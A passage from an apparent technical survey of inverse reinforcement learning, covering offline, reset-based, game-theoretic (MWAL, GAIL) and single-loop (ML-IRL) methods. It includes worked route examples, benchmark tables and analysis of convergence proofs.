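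Wei and colleagues then compared the methods on three simulated robots, with ten expert demonstrations and three sets of other transitions for each robot. BM-IRL or a simplified version of it for large $\lambda$ scored highest in six of the nine settings and came very close in two more. Offline maximum-likelihood IRL was clearly better in the ninth setting, where the data covered little of the expert's behaviour and planning for the worst case was probably too cautious. CLARE did less well on two of the robots, as they had expected, because it needs more expert data. On the third robot, most methods scored about the same. BM-IRL's training was also unstable, and its performance sometimes moved between near-optimal and mediocre.

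Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, does without a model of the dynamics. The inner solve is conservative Q-learning, which fits $Q$ to the soft Bellman equation on recorded transitions and adds the penalty

$$\alpha\,\Big[\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\Big].$$

This lowers the values of actions that don't appear in the data relative to those that do. The outer update fits $r_\theta(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, which comes from solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward. It can't use the likelihood gradient, because the likelihood depends on $Q$, which the algorithm holds fixed while it changes the reward.

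If $Q$ satisfied that equation exactly, this step would return the reward it started with. Any new information must therefore come from the penalty, which is $-\alpha$ times the log-probability of the recorded action. But the penalty applies to the whole dataset, so it also favours non-experts' actions if the dataset contains them. Park proves that the loop converges, but the proof assumes that each full round shrinks the distance between any two settings of $\theta$, which is most of what is needed to show convergence.

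With one demonstration, BiCQL-ML did better than behavioural cloning and two other imitation methods, DAC and ValueDICE, on three of four simulated robots. With ten demonstrations, it matched or beat them on all four. Park didn't compare it with offline maximum-likelihood IRL, CLARE or BM-IRL. He tested each learned reward by using it to train a new policy with soft actor-critic in the simulator, so these results don't show how well a policy trained on recorded data alone would do.

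### Why the inner solve can be harder than the task

When the learner can interact with the environment, it still has to find good behaviour by exploring. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes the standard loop wasteful. Their argument has four premises:

1. In every round, the loop solves a reinforcement learning problem for a new reward, chosen to separate the expert from the learner.
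2. Without a good planner, the learner has to explore to solve this problem. In the worst case, the number of interactions grows exponentially with the length of the task.
3. The learner doesn't need the best policy for each of these rewards. It only has to do as well as the expert.
4. The demonstrations show which states the expert visits, and a learner that starts from the states a strong policy visits doesn't have to search the whole environment.

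The standard loop therefore turns imitation into a series of harder problems and ignores the information that would make them easier.

For the second premise, Swamy and colleagues use a tree in which each of $|A|$ actions leads to a new branch at each of $T$ steps. The expert always takes the leftmost branch, and each candidate reward is 1 at a single endpoint and 0 everywhere else. No earlier reward indicates which endpoint that is, so the solver needs on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions to find it. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million endpoints.

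This is a worst case, and many real rewards give some guidance along the way. Imitation itself isn't hard in this tree, because a behavioural clone could copy the expert and go left every time. The difficulty comes entirely from using reinforcement learning to find the policy.

The third premise is less obvious than it looks. If the loop fully solves each forward problem before updating the reward, the expert may be far from optimal for the current reward, and a solver that only searches near the expert's states may miss the best policy. Swamy and colleagues concluded in an early draft that expert states couldn't help such algorithms, but later proved that they can. If the learner does as well as the expert in every round, a suitable sequence of reward updates will eventually find any reward under which the learner does worse on average.

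### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues turn this argument into two algorithms. Moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP) learns a separate policy for each time step, starting with the last. For step $t$, it places the learner in a state the expert visited at that step, tries a random action, and follows the policies it has already learned for the later steps. It chooses the policy for step $t$ whose results are hardest to distinguish from the expert's under any candidate reward. No-regret moment matching (NRMM) learns one policy for all steps. It starts the learner from an expert state at a random time and improves the policy over the rest of the episode.

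With probability at least $1-\delta$, each iteration of either algorithm reaches an error of at most $\varepsilon$ after

$$O\!\left(\log\!\left(\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal F|}{\delta}\right)\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

interactions, where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards. In the tree, the logarithm adds roughly another factor of $T$. Doubling the length of the task therefore multiplies this cost by about 16, whereas it squares the number of endpoints that the standard loop has to search. MMDP needs $T$ iterations. NRMM continues until its average error is low enough, and how long that takes depends on the problem.

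The saving comes with a loss of accuracy. If the average training error is $\bar\varepsilon$, the learner's return can be as much as $\bar\varepsilon T^2$ below the expert's, and Swamy and colleagues construct a case where the gap is that large. Suppose the learner makes a fatal mistake at the first step with probability $\bar\varepsilon T$ and never errs afterwards. Its average error over $T$ steps is only $\bar\varepsilon$, but each fatal mistake lowers its return by about $T$. Most training runs start from states that the expert reached safely, so training doesn't show how much harm the mistake does. The standard loop always starts from the beginning, and its loss grows only linearly with $T$.

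Behavioural cloning has the same quadratic worst case as MMDP and needs no interaction. MMDP's advantage is that it can account for the learner's later mistakes. Suppose the task is to stay in the top two of three rows, and the expert always keeps to the middle one. If the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, copying the expert on the first step will sometimes lead to the bottom row. MMDP's trial runs include these slips, so it learns to move up on the first step, and a slip then ends in the middle row.

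FILTER starts the learner from an expert state with probability $\alpha$ and from an ordinary start state otherwise. The learner's loss is at most the smaller of $\bar\varepsilon T^2$ and $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}T$, where $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}$ is the average error from ordinary starts. However, there is no proof that training on this mixture makes either error small.

Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on simulated walking robots and on large mazes, with 25 demonstrations per task. To make the walking tasks harder, they sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. In four of the five environments, FILTER needed fewer interactions than a much-improved version of GAIL to find strong policies. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 worked better than 1 for walking, perhaps because the robot also has to learn to start moving from rest. In the mazes, where the main difficulty is finding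 the way, an $\alpha$ of 1 worked best.

All these algorithms need an environment that can start the learner in any state the expert visited, not just the usual starting states. Many simulators can do this if the demonstrations record the full state, including velocities. It is rarely possible in the real world, where, for example, nobody can place a car halfway round a bend at full speed.

### Expert data without resets

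*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removes this requirement. Its model-free algorithm, HyPE, starts the learner from its usual initial states but fits $Q$ to a mixture of the learner's and the expert's transitions. The critic can then learn the value of states the learner has not yet reached, so the policy has less to discover by chance. This can be as simple as adding the demonstrations to the stored transitions of soft actor-critic.

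*Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) introduced a more recent method, CDRED, and reports that it got better results than HyPE with fewer interactions on three simulated walking and running tasks, including one with a humanoid that has many state variables. But CDRED learns a model of the environment and uses a different kind of reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the forward solver.

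## The loop as a game between reward and policy

Whichever forward solver it uses, the loop contains two steps with opposite aims. The outer update looks for a reward under which the expert does better than the learner, and the inner solve looks for a policy that removes the difference. This makes the loop a game between two imaginary players, one choosing the reward and the other the policy:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\; U(\pi,r), \qquad U(\pi,r) = \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a).$$

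Here $U$ is the return gap, with no entropy term, and $\mathcal R$ is the family of candidate rewards. The game is zero-sum because one player gains what the other loses. A policy's worst-case gap is its largest gap under any reward in the family. If the family contains the expert's true reward, the learner's return under that reward can't fall short of the expert's by more than this gap.

In the route problem with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, the gap is $\theta\,(0.4-\mu(\pi))$, so the worst-case gap is $|0.4-\mu(\pi)|$, the distance between the expert's average and the learner's. A learner that never crosses grass has a worst-case gap of 0.4, because the expert might like grass. The worst-case gap is zero for two policies from earlier sections: the mixture of 80% grass-free and 20% two-cell trips, and the soft-optimal policy for $\theta=-1.06$.

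The game doesn't favour either of them until the policy player also pays $-\lambda H(\pi)$, a bonus for entropy with weight $\lambda$. The soft-optimal policy has an entropy of 0.81 and the mixture 0.50, so the bonus selects the soft-optimal policy. The reward that supports this choice is $\theta=-1.06\,\lambda$. (If $\lambda$ is above about 0.94, $\theta$ reaches its limit of $-1$ and the averages no longer match exactly.)

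### Best responses and no-regret play

A best response is a player's best choice given the other player's current one. If each player always plays a best response to the other's last move, they can cycle, as Arbital points out. Suppose the learner avoids the grass. The reward player answers with $\theta=1$, the learner takes the two-cell route, the reward player switches to $\theta=-1$, and the learner goes back to avoiding the grass. Averaging doesn't help, because the learner takes each route half the time and so crosses one grass cell on average instead of 0.4.

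At least one player therefore has to take the past into account. A player's regret after $n$ rounds is the difference between what the best single choice would have earned in hindsight and what the player actually earned. For the reward player this is

$$\text{Regret}_n = \max_{r}\sum_{i=1}^n U(\pi_i,r) - \sum_{i=1}^n U(\pi_i,r_i).$$

A method is no-regret if its average regret, $\text{Regret}_n/n$, falls to zero whatever the opponent does. Gradient steps of a suitable size have this property.

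*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) divides algorithms into two classes. In a dual algorithm, the reward player uses a no-regret method and the policy player gives a best response by solving the forward problem. In a primal algorithm, the roles are reversed. The paper classes maximum margin planning, maximum entropy IRL and Abbeel and Ng's algorithms as dual.

For a dual algorithm, a short argument bounds the final gap. Let $\bar\pi$ be the mixture that draws one of the $n$ policies at random at the start of each run. Its occupancy measure is the average of theirs, so

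$$\max_r U(\bar\pi,r) = \max_r \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n U(\pi_i,r) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n U(\pi_i,r_i) + \frac{\text{Regret}_n}{n} \;\le\; \frac{\text{Regret}_n}{n}.$$

The inequality holds because each $\pi_i$ is the best policy for $r_i$, so it does at least as well as the expert under that reward. The mixture's worst-case gap is therefore no larger than the average regret. This is how the strictly optimal learner in the route problem could match the expert on average while its reward kept cycling. If the forward solver falls short of the best return by up to $\delta$ in each round, the bound grows by $\delta$.

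In a primal algorithm, the roles are reversed. The reward player always picks the reward that gives the largest gap between the expert and the current policy. If the policy class contains the expert, the policy player could have kept every gap at zero by copying the expert, so its regret bounds the average gap.

Primal algorithms don't necessarily need less computation. In the version Swamy and colleagues wrote out in 2023, the policy player finds the best policy for the average of all the rewards so far. The policy tends to change slowly because each new reward has less effect on the average, but every round still involves a full forward solve.

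As with Abbeel and Ng's algorithms, the guarantee doesn't cover the last policy on its own. Swamy and colleagues solve this in the 2021 paper by adding entropy to the best response, which lets them extract a single policy. They prove that the number of outer rounds needed to reach any desired accuracy grows only polynomially with that accuracy and the length of the task. The proof covers finite environments and unrestricted policies, and it takes the forward solver as given.

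### Multiplicative weights

Syed and Schapire (2007) developed MWAL, a complete algorithm of this kind, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the designer knows the sign of every weight. If the designer defines each feature so that more of it is better, the weights $w$ can be nonnegative and add up to 1.

The game then has a matrix with one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy:

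$$G(i,j) = \mu_i(\pi_j) - \mu_{E,i}.$$

Each entry is the learner's value on one feature minus the expert's, so the learner now tries to maximize the payoff. The reward player chooses weights on the rows, and the policy player chooses a mixture of the columns.

Suppose the robot's designer knows that less grass and less time are both good. The grass-free and one-cell routes each take three minutes, and the two-cell route takes one minute. The expert's ten trips average 0.4 grass cells and 2.8 minutes, which gives this matrix.

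| Feature | Two cells | One cell | No grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less grass | −1.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Less time | +1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A linear program could solve a game this small. In a real MDP, though, the number of deterministic policies is astronomical, so nobody could even write the matrix down. MWAL only needs the column that is best for the current weights, which is the solution to a forward problem. It starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

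1. Solve the forward problem for the reward $\sum_i w_i\phi_i$.
2. Compute the new policy's feature expectations.
3. Multiply each weight by $\beta^{\tilde G(i)}$ and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

$\tilde G(i)$ is the learner's lead on feature $i$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $\beta = 1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T})$ for $k$ features and $T$ rounds. Since $\beta$ is below 1, a feature on which the learner leads loses weight relative to one on which it trails. In the example, each round on the grass-free route shifts weight from grass to time, until the two-cell route becomes the best answer. Taking that route then shifts weight back to grass. Over many rounds, the learner takes the two-cell route about 15% of the time and the grass-free route about 85%.

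That mixture averages 0.3 grass cells and 2.7 minutes, so it beats the expert by 0.1 on both features. It is therefore better than the expert for any non-negative true weights. The expert does worse because it sometimes takes the one-cell route, which is no quicker than the grass-free one. Abbeel and Ng's algorithms would match the expert's averages, including the effect of this mistake.

The value of the game, $v^*$, is the lead that the learner can guarantee, here 0.1. It is never negative, because the best policy for any fixed weights is at least as good as the expert. Leaving aside approximation errors, Syed and Schapire prove that with enough demonstrations the learner's return is at least the expert's plus $v^*-\varepsilon$ after

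$$T = \frac{9\ln k}{2\,(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}, \qquad \varepsilon' = \varepsilon/3,$$

rounds. With 64 features and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, this is about 17,000 rounds, so the bound is conservative. But it grows very slowly with the number of features. Going from 64 to 128 raises it by 17%, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound more than doubles.

The advantage depends on giving each feature the right sign. If the expert enjoys walking on grass, the learner in the example does worse on what the expert wants. A designer who is unsure about a feature can include both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, beating the expert on one feature means doing equally worse on its negative, so $v^*$ is zero and the algorithm goes back to matching the expert.

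Syed and Schapire tested MWAL on a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm reproduced this rate, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection algorithm copied that too, but MWAL drove at medium speed without collisions. It did the same with no expert, which amounts to setting $\mu_E$ to zero. MWAL didn't infer what the second expert wanted, because the designer had already ruled it out by choosing the signs.

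MWAL is dual by the definitions above, because it changes its weights gradually and solves the forward problem again for each new set. Swamy and colleagues, however, list it as primal in their 2023 paper.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

MWAL's game is small on the reward side, with one row per feature. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* introduced GAIL, which allows a separate reward for every state-action pair and uses a penalty $\psi(r)$ to prevent overfitting. They start from regularised IRL:

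$$\max_r\;\min_\pi\; U(\pi,r) - \lambda H(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

If $\psi$ is convex and the family of rewards is unrestricted, the maximum and the minimum can change places, a step that *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) also uses in restating the method. The inner problem is then a maximisation over $r$, and the policy affects it only through the difference in occupancy measures:

$$\min_\pi\; \psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi) - \lambda H(\pi), \qquad \psi^*(d) = \max_r \Big[\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a) - \psi(r)\Big].$$

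So a penalty on the reward amounts to a measure of mismatch between the two agents.

| Penalty on the reward | Resulting mismatch |
|---|---|
| None | Infinite unless the occupancy measures are equal |
| Zero for feature weights of length at most 1, infinite otherwise | Distance between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng |
| Zero for nonnegative weights that add up to 1, infinite otherwise | Learner's largest deficit on any feature, as in Syed and Schapire |
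| GAIL's penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence |

GAIL's penalty applies to positive rewards and is infinite for all others:

$$\psi(r) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,\big[r(s,a) - \log(1-e^{-r(s,a)})\big].$$

Substituting it into $\psi^*$ cancels the expert's reward and leaves $\sum_{s,a}\big[\rho_E\log(1-e^{-r}) - \rho_\pi\, r\big]$. Now let $D = 1-e^{-r}$, which lies between 0 and 1. The expression becomes

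$$\max_D\; \sum_{s,a}\big[\rho_E(s,a)\log D(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)\log(1-D(s,a))\big].$$

This is the standard objective for training a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. $D$ is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon's discriminator estimates the probability that it came from the learner, so their formulas swap $D$ and $1-D$.) The best discriminator is $D = \rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, which makes the objective equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence plus a constant. This divergence adds up how far each occupancy measure is from the average of the two, and is zero only when they are equal.

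Reversing the substitution gives the policy's reward, $r = -\log(1-D)$. As an example, we can treat the route problem as a single choice among three routes, with a learner that starts by choosing at random.

| Route | Expert's share | Learner's share | $D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| One cell | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| No grass | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 1.13 |

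The learner should move towards the grass-free route, but not all the way. If it took that route every time, the ideal discriminator would be certain that any trip across grass came from the expert, and the reward for crossing grass would be infinite. GAIL therefore takes small steps on both sides:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take one gradient step to improve the discriminator.
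3. Improve the policy under the reward $-\log(1-D)$, using TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy changes in one step.

In GAIL, neither the reward nor the policy is a full best response to the other, so the bound on averaged play doesn't apply directly, even though Swamy and colleagues class GAIL as primal.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks in 2016. Their experts were policies trained with TRPO on the true reward, and each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs. The baselines were behavioural cloning and two methods that restrict the reward to a linear family, one using Abbeel and Ng's family and the other Syed and Schapire's. The table shows average scores on five of the tasks.

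| Task and number of demonstrations | Expert | Behavioural cloning | Abbeel and Ng's family | Syed and Schapire's family | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Half-cheetah, 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Four-legged ant, 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,052 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Reaching arm, 4 | −4 | −11 | – | – | −67 |

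The linear families did well on the hopper but badly on the ant, where they scored below a policy that acts at random. GAIL's lead probably comes from its more flexible reward, since all three reward-based methods had the same policy network and the same amount of interaction. Behavioural cloning did better than GAIL on the reaching arm.

GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Training the humanoid took 75 million state-action pairs, and Ho and Ermon say that GAIL needed about as much interaction as training the experts on the true reward. They suggested reducing this by starting from a policy trained with behavioural cloning.

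### The correspondence with generative adversarial networks

GAIL takes its name from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce data that a discriminator can't distinguish from real data. In GAIL, the policy is the generator and the expert's state-action pairs are the real data.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved a more exact correspondence for guided cost learning, the sampling method from the previous section. Let $q(\zeta)$ be the probability that the current policy produces path $\zeta$. Instead of a free-form classifier, they use the discriminator

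$$D_\theta(\zeta) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(\zeta)}/Z}{e^{r_\theta(\zeta)}/Z + q(\zeta)},$$

where $r_\theta(\zeta)$ is the path's total reward and $Z$ is a trainable number. Training this discriminator turns out to be maximum entropy IRL, for three reasons:

- The value of $Z$ that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-weighted estimate of the sum over all paths.
- With that $Z$, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient of the negative log-likelihood.
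- The generator's loss is $\mathbb E_q[\log(1-D_\theta)-\log D_\theta] = \mathbb E_q[\log q - r_\theta] + \log Z$. Minimising it maximises expected reward plus entropy, which is the forward problem.

The result assumes that the algorithm can compute $q(\zeta)$, which is impossible for many GANs, that $Z$ is at its optimal value, and that the gradient treats the importance weights as constants. The formulas also assume deterministic dynamics, although Finn and colleagues expect the analysis to remain largely the same when outcomes are random. The result also requires a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) distinguishes this method, which matches distributions over trajectories, from GAIL, which matches occupancy measures.

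### Is adversarial training unstable?

Chen and colleagues write that the adversarial form often makes training unstable, and they attribute this to fragile approximations and sensitivity to settings such as step sizes. A small calculation shows that the game itself can also cause instability.

Describe the learner in the route problem only by its average number of grass cells, $m$, and let both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time:

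$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 0.1\,(0.4-m), \qquad m \leftarrow m + 0.1\,\theta.$$

The solution is $\theta=0$ and $m=0.4$, but the players spiral away from it. Their distance from it grows by about 0.5% each round, doubling every 139 rounds until they reach the limits on $\theta$ or $m$. This happens even with exact gradients and without neural networks or sampling noise.

An entropy term can make the same steps spiral inwards near the solution. If the learner always uses the highest-entropy policy with average $m$ and receives a bonus of $\lambda H$, this happens for any $\lambda$ above about 0.04. With smaller steps, a smaller $\lambda$ is enough. A penalty on the reward can have a similar damping effect, and GAIL's classifier objective includes one.

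The proofs for averaged play and for entropy-regularised best responses therefore show that the adversarial form isn't inherently unstable. But they assume that one player can find its best response and that the problem is convex in the right variables. The first assumption fails when the policy takes one noisy step per round, and the second fails when the reward is a neural network.

Practical fixes mostly limit how fast the policy or the reward can change. TRPO does this for GAIL's policy. Swamy and colleagues report that gradient penalties, which stop the discriminator from changing too sharply between similar inputs, help their primal algorithm, AdVIL. Their dual algorithm, AdRIL, compares the expert with all the learner's past policies instead of only the latest, so one unusual policy can't change the reward sharply. AdRIL then solves a forward problem with an entropy term.

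AdRIL outperformed GAIL in every simulated environment used to compare them. It also avoided the sudden performance collapses of SQIL, a similar method that never updates its reward, which suggests that correcting the reward during training can make an algorithm more stable. AdRIL's advantage over GAIL is harder to interpret because the two differ in both their family of rewards and their update. Other researchers avoid the adversarial form by updating the reward and policy together on a single likelihood objective, which the next section covers.

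### Why the final discriminator is a poor reward

When GAIL's learner matches the expert perfectly, $\rho_\pi=\rho_E$, so nothing distinguishes the two and the ideal discriminator is $D=1/2$ everywhere. The reward is then $-\log(1/2)\approx 0.69$ for every state-action pair. In the single-choice version of the route problem, a new robot trained on this reward would have no reason to avoid grass, even though the algorithm that produced the reward succeeded.

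An entropy term preserves a little information in the final reward. The policy has to be soft-optimal for that reward at temperature $\lambda$, so in the single-choice problem $r = \lambda\log\pi$ plus a constant. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on every task except the reaching arm, where they tried values such as 0.001. At 0.001, the rewards for the grass-free and two-cell routes would differ by only about 0.002, and a trained network's errors could easily hide that difference.

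This is why *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't count GAIL as full IRL. Ho and Ermon wanted a policy and, as *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes, did not analyse the learned reward. In practice the discriminator never becomes ideal, but its final form still depends on the last few policies it was trained on.

The discriminator of Finn and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it receives $q(\zeta)$ separately. Its output also falls to $1/2$ when the learner matches the expert, but the reward is then $r_\theta(\zeta) = \log q(\zeta) + \log Z$. In the route problem, a reward with a free value for each route would end at the values that matched all three shares in the worked example. These values still penalise grass, but they are scores for complete routes in one particular park. Adversarial IRL, which a later section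 covers, applies the same idea to single steps and tries to separate the reward from potential shaping.

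## Updating the reward before the forward problem is solved

A nested method solves the forward problem fully or almost fully before each outer update, which then makes that solution out of date. Single-loop methods avoid much of this work. They improve the policy by one or a few steps, update the reward, and continue training the same policy. But the likelihood gradient compares the expert with a soft-optimal learner, and a partly trained policy isn't soft-optimal.

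### The bias from an unfinished inner solve

Suppose the forward solver in the route problem starts with a value of zero for every state and stops after one sweep of soft value iteration. At $\theta = 0$, both actions at A get equal values, because one sweep doesn't account for the further choice at R that "long" leads to. The learner therefore picks each action with probability one half, at A and at R. It takes the two-cell route on 50% of trips and the one-cell route on 25%, for an average of 1.25 grass cells. The soft-optimal learner averages 1, so the first gradient is $0.4 - 1.25 = -0.85$ instead of $-0.6$.

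This error is a bias, so running the policy more often would only measure the wrong average more precisely. It doesn't disappear in later rounds either. If the solver restarts from zero every time, the loop stops when the half-solved policy averages 0.4 grass cells, which happens at $\theta \approx -1.15$ instead of the correct $-1.06$.

A warm start fixes this by beginning each inner solve with the values from the previous round, which are nearly right if $\theta$ has changed only a little. With one sweep per round and a step size of 1, the first update still moves $\theta$ to $-0.85$, and the next three move it to $-0.89$, $-0.96$ and $-1.00$. As $\theta$ settles, the sweeps from successive rounds together bring the stored value of R to the correct value for $\theta$, and the loop converges to $-1.06$.

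### Why the policy has to change faster than the reward

Warm starts work only if the reward moves slowly enough for the policy to follow. Zeng and colleagues make this precise. Let $e_k$ be the largest difference, in round $k$, between the soft action-values of the current policy and those of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. They show that

$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + 2L_q\,\|\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}\|,$$

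where $L_q$ limits how much an action-value can change per unit of $\theta$. The first term is the error left over from the previous round, which one policy step multiplies by at most $\gamma$. The second is the new error that comes from changing the reward.

If $\theta$ never moves by more than $\Delta$ in a round, the error eventually falls to at most about $2L_q\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_q = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.001$, this bound is 0.2. Halving $\Delta$ halves the bound, but the reward then takes longer to reach a good value.

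This arrangement is called two-timescale optimisation, with the policy changing on the fast timescale and the reward on the slow one. Wei and colleagues also use it to train BM-IRL.

### ML-IRL line by line

The 2022 algorithm of Zeng and colleagues, ML-IRL, takes one policy step and one reward step per round:

```
Input:  starting θ and π, demonstrations, step size α

repeat K times:
1   Q  ← soft action-values of π under r_θ
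2   π  ← policy proportional to exp(Q) in every state
3   τE ← one demonstration
4   τL ← one run of π
5   g  ← Σ γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t,a_t) over τE  −  the same sum over τL
6   θ  ← θ + α g
```

Line 1 evaluates the learner's current policy instead of looking for the best one. Line 2 then makes actions with higher values more probable. Together they form one step of soft policy iteration. For a fixed reward, this step never lowers any soft action-value, and repeating it leads to the soft-optimal policy. Lines 3 to 5 estimate the likelihood gradient from one run of each agent, using the current policy in place of the soft-optimal one. Line 6 is the outer update.

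In the route problem, with a uniform starting policy, $\alpha = 1$ and exact averages in place of single runs, the first three updates take $\theta$ to $-0.600$, $-0.832$ and $-0.934$. Solving the forward problem fully each time gives $-0.600$, $-0.822$ and $-0.928$. The two sequences are close partly because the route problem has at most two decisions in a row, so one step of policy iteration brings the policy close to the forward problem's solution.

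### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem of Zeng and colleagues has two stated assumptions. First, under any policy, the distribution of the agent's state must converge geometrically to a long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the starting state. Second, the gradient of the reward with respect to $\theta$ must be bounded and must not change abruptly as $\theta$ changes. Line 1 must also compute the soft action-values exactly.

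The step size is $\alpha_0/K^\sigma$, where $K$ is the planned number of rounds. It stays the same during a run but is smaller in longer runs. The average squared gradient of the likelihood is then of order

$$K^{-\sigma} + K^{-(1-\sigma)} + K^{-1}.$$

A large $\sigma$ makes the reward change too slowly, and a small one makes it change too fast for the policy to keep up with it. The best compromise is $\sigma = 1/2$, which gives a rate of $K^{-1/2}$. The average gap between the learner's log-probabilities and the soft-optimal ones shrinks at the same rate. Running four times as many rounds therefore halves both bounds. These bounds apply to the average over all rounds, so the final $\theta$ may be worse than an earlier one.

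For a linear reward, the likelihood that Zeng and colleagues use is concave, so a reward where the gradient is zero is the best in the family. For a nonlinear reward, the theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small. This can happen at a poor solution, as it did for the network with one hidden unit in the section on how the reward is written.

The theorem doesn't fully cover the experiments. They replace lines 1 and 2 with soft actor-critic, which starts each round from the previous networks and trains for ten episodes. The algorithm then samples five trajectories from the learner and takes one gradient step on the reward. The reward is a neural network with ReLU units, which output $\max(0, x)$. Its gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, so the reward doesn't satisfy the second assumption.

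Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five simulated robots, using one expert trajectory per task and six random seeds. On the four-legged ant, a version whose reward depends on both states and actions averaged 4,984, compared with 5,926 for the expert, 1,154 for GAIL and 4,572 for f-IRL (explained below). ML-IRL beat GAIL by a wide margin on most tasks, but its lead over f-IRL was often small compared with the variation between runs. On the one-legged hopper, for example, ML-IRL scored 3,122 with a spread of 287, and f-IRL scored 3,075 with a spread of 237.

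A reward learned on a normal ant was also used to train an ant with two disabled legs. A state-only version of ML-IRL scored 188 and f-IRL 156, while training on the true reward gave 320.

### Global optimality for very wide networks

Two gaps remain in this theory. Exact action-values are unavailable in large environments, and a neural reward might get stuck at a poor solution. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, address both for a particular type of network,

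$$r_\theta(x) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\,\max(0,\,\theta_j^\top x),$$

where $x$ is a vector of length 1 that describes the state and action, $m$ is the number of hidden units, and each $b_j$ is a random sign that stays fixed. Training changes only the weights $\theta_j$. A second network of the same form estimates $Q$.

The single-loop algorithm replaces the exact evaluation with one temporal-difference step. It takes a single transition from $s$ to $s'$ and moves $Q(s,a)$ slightly towards $r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$. It then sets the policy proportional to $\exp(Q)$, computing $Q$ with an average of the $Q$-network's weights so far, and takes one gradient step on the reward.

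The average squared gradient falls as $K^{-1/8}$, apart from an error that depends on the width of the network. At this rate, halving the squared gradient takes about $2^8 = 256$ times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for ML-IRL with exact evaluation.

The argument for global optimality relies on how very wide networks behave. Each weight in such a network has to move only slightly to change the output, so few hidden units switch on or off during training. The output is then almost linear in $\theta$, as if the hidden units were random features. For a fixed policy, the return gap is therefore concave in $\theta$, up to an error of order $1/\sqrt m$. Zhang and colleagues rewrite the likelihood problem as a game with an entropy term and use this near-concavity to show that any point with zero gradient is a global optimum in the limit of infinite width.

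Besides the assumption about long-run state distributions, they need two more:

- The soft Bellman update must bring any two linearised $Q$-networks closer together. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption strong.
- The state-action vectors must be well spread out, so that few of them lie close to the point where a hidden unit switches on.

Some details of the published theorem are inconsistent. Its $Q$-network weights must stay within a distance $B$ of their starting values, so with the factor $1/m$ in the formula, the output can change by at most $B/\sqrt m$. The theorem's error terms vanish as $m$ grows only if $B$ grows more slowly than $m^{1/5}$, but then the network's output also shrinks to zero. A factor of $1/\sqrt m$, which is common in this kind of analysis, would avoid the problem, so the formula may contain a mistake.

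The step sizes have a similar problem. The theorem requires $\sigma$ to be between 0 and 1, but the text sets it to $-1/8$. Any value from $1/8$ to $7/8$ would give the stated rate. But the step size for $Q$ shrinks as $K^{-3/4}$, so the reward's step size is smaller in long runs only if $\sigma$ is above $3/4$.

The optimality argument also assumes that the likelihood of the recorded data is identical to the min-max objective. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result, covered earlier, shows that the two can differ when outcomes are random and the data are finite. The argument then applies to the min-max objective.

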